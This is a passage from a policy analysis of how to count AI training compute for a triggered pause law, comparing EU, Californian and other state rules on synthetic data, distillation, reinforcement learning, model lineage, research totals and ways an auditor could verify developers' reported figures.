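In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

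While the Commission was preparing the guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked it to remove this item. The paper argues that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to be used in the final training mix, and that a company cannot isolate the compute used to generate the portion it keeps. The rule on discarded samples answers part of this objection, because a developer that counts the compute for everything it generated for a model does not need to isolate that portion.

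If a company trains five models on the same pool of synthetic text, the general rule would apparently count all the compute used to generate that text toward each model. A company that buys synthetic text through another developer's paid service may not know how many parameters the service's model has, so it can only guess how many operations were used to generate the text.

Erben and colleagues argued that the compute used to generate synthetic data should not count. A developer can reuse the data for any model, as it can human-written text, and an auditor inspecting a dataset would struggle to tell which parts a model generated, let alone which model. They acknowledged that the recital expressly includes synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

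The exemption for public data gives developers a way to lower their totals. A company just above the threshold could publish its synthetic data, and the annex would no longer require it to count the compute used to generate that data. Its rivals would get the data for free, but the company might accept that if it could keep working through a pause. The Commission's reason for the exemption applies to developers that collect text from the web and cannot tell which of it a model wrote, but not to the developer that generated the text. A pause law could therefore count all the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic data, whether or not it publishes the data.

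Developers also use models to prepare training material in ways that the list does not mention. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also filter existing text for quality. If a model with 100 billion active parameters reads 20 trillion tokens once, that takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. The general rule probably covers this work because the work improves the final model, but a developer could argue otherwise.

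#### Distillation

Epoch AI explains that distillation uses compute to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. The EU counts training the student but not training the teacher. It appears to count running the teacher when the outputs are not public, because they are a kind of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would also count running the teacher but not training it, if the teacher no longer changes during the student's training.

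The Commission does not explain why it excludes the teacher's training, but including it would produce odd figures. Training a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. If those operations were added to every student's total, a model small enough to run on a phone would count as having used more training compute than GPT-4.

The exclusion is still a serious weakness in a triggered pause, because a rival may distil the triggering model itself. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could then count as up to 5 × 10^25. This would overcount some students, because how much a student gains depends on the teacher and on how the developer uses it. But it would at least account for distillation without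 adding all of the teacher's training compute to every student's total.

#### Reward models

A reward model grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU does not count the compute used to train the reward model toward the other model's total. Erben and colleagues give a reason for this that the Commission does not, which is that nobody can reliably say how much the compute spent on an auxiliary model improves the main one.

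Epoch AI thinks regulators are missing something important about reward models, which grade the main model's answers during training. Companies may generate millions of answers to build a good reward model, and the quality of its grading largely determines what the main model learns. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Commission does not exclude the compute used to run a reward model, as opposed to training it, so the general rule suggests that developers should count that compute.

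#### Memory, precision and safety training

The count excludes operations spent recalculating results to save memory. To work backwards through a model, the computer needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about 2 operations per parameter for each token, which would raise the total for the 100-billion-parameter model from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 without making it more capable. Without the exclusion, two developers with identical models could report different figures.

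The Commission also tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Lower precision lets a chip perform more operations per second, but Erben and colleagues say it makes little difference to the capability gained per operation. They expect more difficulty with experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For these, they calculate from energy use that the usual 6 operations per parameter and token could fall to 0.16, so the same pretraining run would count as 3.2 × 10^23 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^25. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. A developer that trained mostly with integers might therefore claim to fall outside the European figure, so a scope test should use California's wording.

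The industry paper *Key concerns* warns that, under a cumulative count, a company just below a threshold might avoid even a minor safety modification. Erben and colleagues nevertheless advise against exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities and can itself improve them. Safety training also usually uses too little compute to matter. They calculate that one common method of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations for Tülu 405B, an open model whose original training took 4 × 10^25, or about 80,000 times as many. An addition that small would push a developer over a threshold only if the developer were already extremely close to it.

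#### Whether the list has changed

The 2025 list appears to be still in use. The European Commission's web page about the document, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, does not mention a revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July. These dates are probably a mistake, because it describes the same 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models as the original guidelines, which the Commission issued on 18 July 2025.

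The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them when technology or experience requires it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. A pause law would need a counting rule in binding text, or companies near the threshold would dispute each item counted.

### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, such as solutions to programming problems. For each token it generates, the computer runs forward through the model once, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter. A grader then scores the attempts. The developer trains the model on some or all of them, at the usual 6 operations per active parameter for each token. If P is the number of active parameters, G the number of tokens generated and T the number of tokens trained on:

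C ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × T

Erben and colleagues used the same figures to estimate the compute for Tülu's preference training. Every token passed once through a fixed copy of the model, at 2 operations per parameter, and once through a training step, at 6 operations per parameter. They therefore multiplied 8 operations by 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens.

The split between training and generation compute depends on how much of the generated text the developer trains on. If it trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If it trains once on only a third of them, generation accounts for half, and with stricter selection it accounts for more than half. A token counts towards T each time the developer trains on it, so reusing good attempts increases training's share.

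Leaving out the compute used to generate the training data can make the figure almost meaningless. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go, is an extreme case. Before each move it searched through many possible continuations, which Erben and colleagues estimate took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training on the resulting move took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the program learned from positions that depended on its own current level of play and would have been much less useful to another model.

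The EU's rule on discarded samples has the same result for language models, because failed attempts are non-public data that the developer had to generate to find the successful ones. California's reference to computing for reinforcement learning most naturally covers both terms too, though its legislators did not say so explicitly.

The formula leaves out the compute used by the grader. A grader that is also a model with 100 billion active parameters and reads every attempt uses about as much compute as generating the attempts did. An ordinary program that checks whether code runs uses far less.

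### A ledger for one model

Suppose that the model from the earlier example, with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, also generated 10 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and trained on 3 trillion, and that 5 trillion of its pretraining tokens were non-public synthetic text from a larger model with 500 billion active parameters. The pretraining figure already includes the compute for training on the synthetic text, so only the compute for generating that text needs a separate line.

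| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Training on 3 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^12) | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating 5 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 5 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 2.08 × 10^25 |

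Suppose a pause binds developers at or above 2 × 10^25 operations. The three counting rules then give different answers for the same model:

| Counting rule | Model's total | Does the pause bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| California's definition, without synthetic data | 1.58 × 10^25 | No |
| EU cumulative count | 2.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

The compute used to generate synthetic data accounts for the difference between the last two rows. It is the largest item after pretraining, although a different model generated the data. If the developer published those 5 trillion tokens, its EU total would drop to 1.58 × 10^25 and the pause would not bind it.

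The EU total is only 4% above the line, so smaller choices about what to count could also change the result, as could an estimation error well within the 30% that the Commission tolerates. Erben and colleagues suggest that, to reduce paperwork, developers might leave out of their detailed tracking any operations that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. That allowance is too generous for deciding which developers a pause binds, because leaving out reinforcement learning, which is 18% of this model's total, would bring the total down to 1.7 × 10^25, below the line.

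The widest count in this example is 1.7 times the narrowest, while a band width of 30 is three times a band width of 10. For most developers, the choice of band width k will therefore matter more than the counting rule. This could change if post-training compute keeps growing.

### Whether adding the stages together still makes sense

According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's total training compute when the EU's legislators drafted the AI Act, so it hardly mattered whether a rule counted the rest. In 2025 Epoch argued that the sum of pretraining and post-training compute was becoming a worse guide to capability, because reasoning training had produced gains like o1's with so little compute.

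Suppose one developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on pretraining alone, and another spends 1.6 × 10^25 on pretraining and 4 × 10^24 on reasoning training. Their totals are equal, but if Epoch is right, the second model will probably be better at hard problems. Equal totals are weaker evidence of equal capability when reasoning training makes up a larger share of compute and when that share varies more between developers.

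Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it in roughly four to seven months. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training occupies most of a developer's chips. The current share is hard to estimate because Erben and colleagues had only DeepSeek's figures, and a share of about 20% in early 2025 is a poor guide to the leading companies' share at the end of 2026.

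If the developer in the ledger did ten times as much reinforcement learning, its cumulative total would rise from about 2.1 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25, and pretraining would make up 22% of that total. Under the pretraining-only rule, its counted compute would stay at 1.2 × 10^25.

This is the main argument against counting pretraining alone. Heim and Koessler are right that scaling laws do not justify adding the stages together, and Epoch's evidence supports this. But their rule would miss most of this developer's work and give developers a reason to move work out of pretraining. They would gain much less from doing so under a cumulative count, since an operation counts the same in either stage.

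A regulator could give post-training operations more weight, for example by counting one operation of reinforcement learning as five operations of pretraining. No one knows the right weight, and it would differ between developers because the benefit of reasoning training depends on how good the pretrained model is and probably also on the grader. The benefit may also fall as developers do more reasoning training. Epoch's warning about models that stay far below a threshold but still have the capabilities it was meant to catch depends on the high returns continuing at larger scale. If they decline, an operation of reasoning training will be worth about as much as an operation of pretraining, and the simple sum will be a better guide than it was in 2025.

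None of the three rules counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider it, because they estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can replace about 99% of the training compute. To include it, a regulator would have to assume how much computation each rival's model would use per answer, which depends on the user as much as the developer. It seems better to leave this computation out of the count and allow for it in the width of the band.

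### Counting the triggering model the same way

A relative band compares two models, so the regulator must count both by the same rule. If the triggering developer and its rival each use 1.7 times their pretraining compute in total, switching from the pretraining rule to the cumulative rule multiplies both figures by 1.7, and the same developers have to stop. The choice of rule changes the result only when developers divide their compute differently between pretraining and later training. A fixed cutoff of 10^25 operations, however, is stricter under the cumulative rule even when all developers divide their compute the same way.

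The next table tests the developer from the ledger against three hypothetical triggering models, with k = 10.

| Triggering model | Pretraining compute | Cumulative compute | Line, pretraining rule | Line, cumulative rule | Ledger developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: almost all pretraining | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Free under the pretraining rule, bound under the cumulative rule |
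| Y: same mix as the ledger developer | 2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Free under both |
| Z: half pretraining | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Bound under both |

A regulator that mixes the two rules can reach a result that neither rule gives. Suppose Y triggers the pause and the regulator has only Y's pretraining compute, which puts the line at 2 × 10^25. If the regulator compares this line with the ledger developer's cumulative total of 2.08 × 10^25, it will order the developer to stop, although the developer is outside the band under either rule. Now suppose Z triggers the pause and the regulator sets the line from Z's cumulative total, 2 × 10^25. If it compares this line with the developer's pretraining compute of 1.2 × 10^25, it will let the developer continue, although either rule would bind it.

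A regulator could easily make these mistakes, because the available figures do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's estimates include compute for pretraining and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the EU counts. A company that filed only in California would have reported a different kind of figure from one that filed in Brussels. Even two EU filings might not be comparable if the Commission changed its list of what counts between them.

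The regulator could avoid most of this by requiring developers to itemize their training compute instead of reporting a single total. It could then calculate every developer's compute under one rule on the day of the finding, and recalculate all the figures if the rule changed. But a breakdown reveals more about a company's methods than a total does, so developers would want stronger guarantees of secrecy.

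Both sides would also have reasons to underreport their compute. By doing so, a rival may fall below the line and keep working, while a triggering developer lowers the line and may stop more of its competitors.

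## Counting repeated runs and whole developers

Because a pause applies to a whole company and compute cutoffs apply to one model at a time, whoever drafts the scope test has to decide how much of a developer's compute to add together. A large developer trains many models in a year, abandons some, builds others on top of older ones, and uses much of its research compute on experiments that never become products.

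### Four possible counts

- The final run is the last uninterrupted pretraining run of a model, plus that model's post-training. This count catches a developer that trained one very large model in one go.
- The lineage adds every earlier run whose weights the model inherits. It also catches a developer that reached the same total in stages.
- The research total is all the compute a developer used for research and development over a period, say the past 12 months, including experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. It catches a developer that does a great deal of work without any single large model.
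- Capacity is the computing power a developer controls on a given day, whether it owns or rents the chips. It catches a company that could start a large run tomorrow, even if it has not trained anything yet.

A regulator can compare the final run and the lineage with C* ÷ k because both describe a model. The research total and capacity describe a whole company, so they need separate thresholds. In a relative band, the regulator would set these by dividing the triggering developer's research total or capacity by k.

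### How far the counts differ

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of all the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development spending. The first two figures come from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs itself, from likely cluster sizes, operation counts and rental prices.

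Two Chinese companies have since disclosed their research compute spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these disclosures with estimates for the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

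These are shares of spending, and experiments probably yield fewer operations per dollar because chips sit idle between runs and during debugging. If OpenAI's other research got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the operations, and total research compute would be about six times that of the final runs instead of ten.

No comparable breakdown seems to be public for a leading developer in 2025 or 2026, although total spending has risen steeply. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on all research and development, not just compute, in 2025, up from $7.81 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including what it used to serve customers, according to Hindustan Times'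 *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

From one model to the next, compute for the final training run can also fall while compute for the whole development process rises. GPT-5 probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in the same period.

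Counting all research compute tends to make followers look further behind than they are. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. On final training runs, Denain and Wu estimate that it spent only about 15 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. A company that already knows what works can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu consider the evidence for this explanation inconclusive, because they have data on only three companies and Z.ai's share of research spending on final runs is close to OpenAI's. If they are right about the mechanism, a research total would be least reliable for identifying the rivals most likely to copy a newly discovered capability.

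Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of five developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, in the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
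| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All five developers in the table are within a factor of three of one another. If OpenAI had triggered a pause at that time, a capacity band with k = 3 would have started at 581,000 chips and, on the median estimates, bound all five. SpaceXAI's interval extends below that threshold, so its inclusion would have been open to dispute. With k = 10, all five would have been clearly inside the band.

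The law would have to count the chips a developer uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A count by ownership would miss both companies and bind the cloud providers that supply them. A count by use would still include the chips that serve customers, and serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Two companies with equal research programmes could have very different chip counts because one has a more popular product.

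### What the EU counts across several runs

The EU's rules come closest to the lineage count. The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pretraining run, and it considers any later development by the same provider, before or after release, part of the same model. A provider therefore cannot restart the count by giving an improved version a new name.

A developer that merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new run from existing weights, must count the compute that produced those weights toward the new model's total. For example, merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train would give a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European cutoff even though neither original was.

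Developers need not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. A company could train 50 small models to find the best settings for a large one without counting the compute used to train them.

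This rule is harder to apply when a developer trains ten full versions of a model and releases the best. The nine rejected versions contributed no weights to the released model, which is a reason to leave out their compute. But the Commission counts rejected samples of synthetic text, and its reason for doing so could also apply to the nine models.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they spend on developing a model, including abandoned branches, because they will otherwise move work into whatever activities the rules exempt. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending that developers leave abandoned branches out. They accept that basic research is a grey area, since a company's projects are never wholly separate, and want developers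 to justify their choices in itemised reports that an auditor can check.

The Commission's rule seems better for judging what a finished model can do. Under the wider rule, two developers with identical models could report very different figures because one had more failed runs. The reason to count failed runs is that they show how much a company has the resources to attempt, but the research total measures that more directly.

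### Building on someone else's model

A pure lineage count, which adds the compute used to train a model's predecessors to the model's own, would bind some very small organisations. If a university group downloads an open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few hours, the count for its version includes all 10^26.

The Commission uses a compute threshold to deal with a similar problem, the modification of existing models. A company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities.

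This is a relative test, since the line depends on the original model. The Commission's reason is that training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. With the usual formula, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × P × new tokens) ÷ (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches the threshold after about 6.7 trillion more, regardless of how many parameters it has. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would give more weight to a light modification of a huge model than to a thorough reworking of a small one.

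If the modifying company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a fixed line of one third of the relevant legal cutoff. That line is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise.

The one-third threshold is too high for a triggered pause. The Commission itself expected few modifications to reach it in 2025. The reasoning training that greatly improved o1 and R1-Zero seems to have stayed below it, so a company that gave an open-weight model similar training would not become a provider. A pause law could set the threshold at perhaps 5% and count the whole lineage's compute when a modification exceeds it. This would still exempt most ordinary fine-tuning.

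Casper and colleagues would instead exempt the compute behind any open resource that a developer gets free from someone else, because everyone already has access to it. They would still count the compute behind a developer's own recent releases, for example those of the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model, continue training it, and leave the earlier compute out of its total. Their exemption is simpler than a fraction, but a pause that used it would not bind a company that turned a strong open model into a dangerous one with little compute of its own.

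### Three hard cases

Suppose the triggering developer's largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations in a single run. Its research total for the past year is 3 × 10^27 operations, and it uses a million H100 chips. With k = 10, the lines are at 3 × 10^25 operations for the final run and the lineage, 3 × 10^26 for the research total, and 100,000 chips for capacity.

| What the rival did | Final run | Lineage | Research total | Capacity |
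|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted a failed run from a saved copy | 2 × 10^25, free | 3.2 × 10^25, bound | 3.08 × 10^26, bound | 80,000, free |
| Restarted a failed run from scratch | 2 × 10^25, free | 2 × 10^25, free | 3.08 × 10^26, bound | 80,000, free |
| Released five models from one base | 2.8 × 10^25, free | 2.8 × 10^25, free | 2 × 10^26, free | 60,000, free |
| Trained four models just below the line | 2.9 × 10^25, free | 2.9 × 10^25, free | 3.66 × 10^26, bound | 150,000, bound |

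#### A failed run

Training runs routinely fail partway and restart from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the repeated work should count twice. In their example, a run fails after 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer returns to a checkpoint saved at 1.2 × 10^25 and trains for another 2 × 10^25.

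The lineage count gives the most sensible result, because the finished model has had 3.2 × 10^25 operations of training. It excludes the 6 × 10^24 operations between the checkpoint and the failure, which had no effect on the finished model's weights. A final-run count that began at the restart would miss more than a third of the training. If the developer starts again from random weights instead, the finished model has had only 2 × 10^25 operations, and under the lineage count the pause rightly doesn't bind the developer.

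The research total includes the failed run either way. The developer's other research took 2.7 × 10^26 operations, so with one successful run from scratch it would have finished the year at 2.9 × 10^26, and the pause would not have bound it. The failed run puts the developer over the threshold, though it gained little from that run.

#### Five models from one base

If a developer uses 2.6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and then trains five versions of it separately, with 2 × 10^24 operations each, every version has a lineage total of 2.8 × 10^25, including the base. Adding up five separate filings would give 1.4 × 10^26, which counts the base five times.

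Under the Commission's approach, all five specialised versions are the same model, but its guidelines do not explain how to add up the training across versions. Counting the base once and adding all the later training gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for the pause to bind the developer. But no version has had more than 2.8 × 10^25 operations of training, and selling five versions does not make any of them more capable. A pause law should therefore count only the training behind the most heavily trained version, unless the developer merges the versions again.

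#### Several models just below the line

The last developer trains four unrelated models with 2.9 × 10^25 operations each and uses 2.5 × 10^26 on other research. The pause does not bind it under either count of a single model's compute, however many such models it trains. If it merged two of them, the lineage count would rise to 5.8 × 10^25 and the pause would bind it.

Under the research total and capacity measures, the pause binds this developer immediately. That seems right if the pause is meant to stop companies that could soon reproduce the capability, since the developer had enough compute to train one model four times as large. It is less clearly right if the pause is meant only for companies that already have the capability.

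### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base the test on the company itself. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Supporters of regulating whole developers argue that legislators can follow a handful of companies and their budgets more easily than training methods, and that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. They add that model-based rules miss dangers that no single model creates. Dozens or hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each takes little compute to train. A capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons may become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it.

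American law already regulates some industries by company and others by product. It regulates many financial companies as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, but it approves medicines one by one because a pill does not usually change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers.

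Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any compute definition must answer. Should compute spent on a failed experimental technique count? If released models keep learning from use, does running them count as training? If a very large model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a small one, does the small model get the same status as the large one? They expect states to answer these questions differently and companies to exploit the inconsistencies, though they don't claim the questions are unanswerable.

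Much of this argument applies well to a triggered pause. The pause order goes to a company, and a spending test would let the regulator draw up most of its list each January, long before any threshold finding. The test would also bind the developer with four models just below the compute line if its budget were large enough.

The most serious objection is that a spending test would miss cheaper rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Other rules might fill that gap in a reporting law, but under a pause, the companies the test missed would keep working while their competitors had to stop.

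MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Either company's salaries and other costs would have to be several times its compute spending for it to reach a $1 billion spending limit. Yet Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to distil it. A company that distils frontier models may come close to a new capability on a small budget. A lower limit would help bind such companies, but it would also bind more companies with large budgets and weak models.

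*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute on different grounds, treating a threshold as a filter that picks out models for further scrutiny. Most of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections matter less if a mistake leads only to a closer look than if it immediately stops a company's work.

A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe rules that would cover a company's activities as a whole once it had trained a single model above 10^26 operations, which they call a sensible intermediate step. A triggered pause based on lineage would work in much the same way, and it could also bind any developer whose research total fell inside a second band. In the example, the lineage rule would then bind the developer that restarted from a checkpoint, and the research total rule would bind the one with four models. Neither would bind the developer with five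 versions of one base model.

Counting total research compute would settle several questions of definition without using spending as the measure. Compute used for failed runs, synthetic data and abandoned techniques would all count, so nobody would have to decide which model it belonged to. The regulator would still have to separate research from serving customers, which would become hard if released models learned continuously. The second band would also bind more companies and require the regulator to check far more than a few large runs.

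### Affiliates and partners

Counting a company's work depends on what the law treats as one company. Developers could divide projects among subsidiaries or partners so that none reached the threshold alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that other fields of law already address this, such as banking, where common-control tests treat companies under the same control as one. They also expect evasion to be conspicuous, because few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

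A pause law could add together the compute of all entities under common control. Casper and colleagues define a developer as including several legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners in a joint project cannot each report only their own share of the training. The law should also count compute that a developer rents, or buys indirectly by paying another company to run models for it.

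The law should add up compute across all companies under the same control, but count only compute used to develop general-purpose models. Google and Meta use many AI chips for work outside their frontier laboratories, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Including all of that in a laboratory's total would overstate the compute it uses for research. If that laboratory triggered a pause, the inflated total would also raise the threshold for being bound by the pause, which could exempt rivals.

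## Whether a regulator could check the figures

Whichever count a pause law adopts, the figures will first come from developers. A company that understates its compute by half could keep working while its competitors pause, so the regulator needs a way to check the figures.

### What developers already file

The EU collects compute figures through its two-week notices. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before pretraining starts, and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations. If the estimate is not above that cutoff, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life in case it passes the cutoff later. The notice gives the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure,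 partly because providers make some estimates before training ends.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers below the cutoff must also keep records of the operations, training time and energy that each model took, and hand them over on request. However, the Act exempts some free and open-source models below the cutoff, which could include an open model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

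Other models may be missing too. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the European market before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory that kept its strongest model in-house might argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

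American states collect much less. California's transparency report covers the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to state how much compute the model used. Only models above 10^26 operations need a report, so a regulator can tell from one that the model exceeded that threshold, but not by how much. The developer doesn't have to publish the report until the model's release.

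New York requires an identical report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement listing their names, offices, owners and contacts, and renew it every two years or when something material changes (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The state office that receives these statements may ask for more information and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), can also make rules, so it could probably demand compute figures without a new statute. But the specific penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day, which would hardly deter a frontier developer facing a pause.

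Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with definitions and thresholds that closely follow California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's summary of the law mentions no compute figure (*IL SB0315*, 2026). The law requires an annual independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors will check compliance with the act rather than compute itself, but a legislature could fairly easily add compute records to the audit.

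Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and British rules in April and found that they all rely on compute figures that developers report. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding undeclared runs. The Commission's newer powers only partly change this, because a demand for information produces more of the developer's own figures and an evaluation measures a model's capabilities rather than its training compute.

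Erben and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to infer a model's pretraining compute from its test scores. This might expose a very large lie about compute, but reasoning training could also explain surprisingly good scores.

### Checking a developer's arithmetic

An auditor can estimate the compute of a single run in two ways. The architecture estimate is the familiar 6 × P × D, from the number of active parameters and training tokens. The hardware estimate starts from the chips:

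C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer used 100,000 chips for 90 days, with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation:

100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

If the developer also reports a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, the architecture estimate is 3.0 × 10^26 and the two estimates agree well. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research that found differences of up to a factor of two when some of the inputs were guesses. The architecture formula itself is fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation that allowed for long documents gave a result only about 6% higher.

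The cross-check is weaker than it looks, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the architecture. They measure how many tokens the cluster processes each second, multiply by 6 × P, and divide by the cluster's peak speed:

U = 6 × P × (D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H)

If a developer calculates utilisation from its reported token count, substituting that figure into the hardware formula cancels N, L and H and leaves 6 × P × D. A developer that halved its reported token count would then report half the utilisation, and its two estimates would still match. The auditor could check whether the reported utilisation was plausible, but the normal range is 20% to 60%, so a developer that really reached 40% could hide almost half its run without reporting an unusual figure. To catch it, the auditor would need a measurement of utilisation that did not depend on the developer's token count.

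Numerical precision can shift the result by another factor of two. A chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If the auditor in the example assumes the 16-bit peak but the developer trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% of the higher peak, the true total is 6.2 × 10^26 operations.

The same ambiguity affects rules about clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a peak of exactly 10^20 at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit precision.

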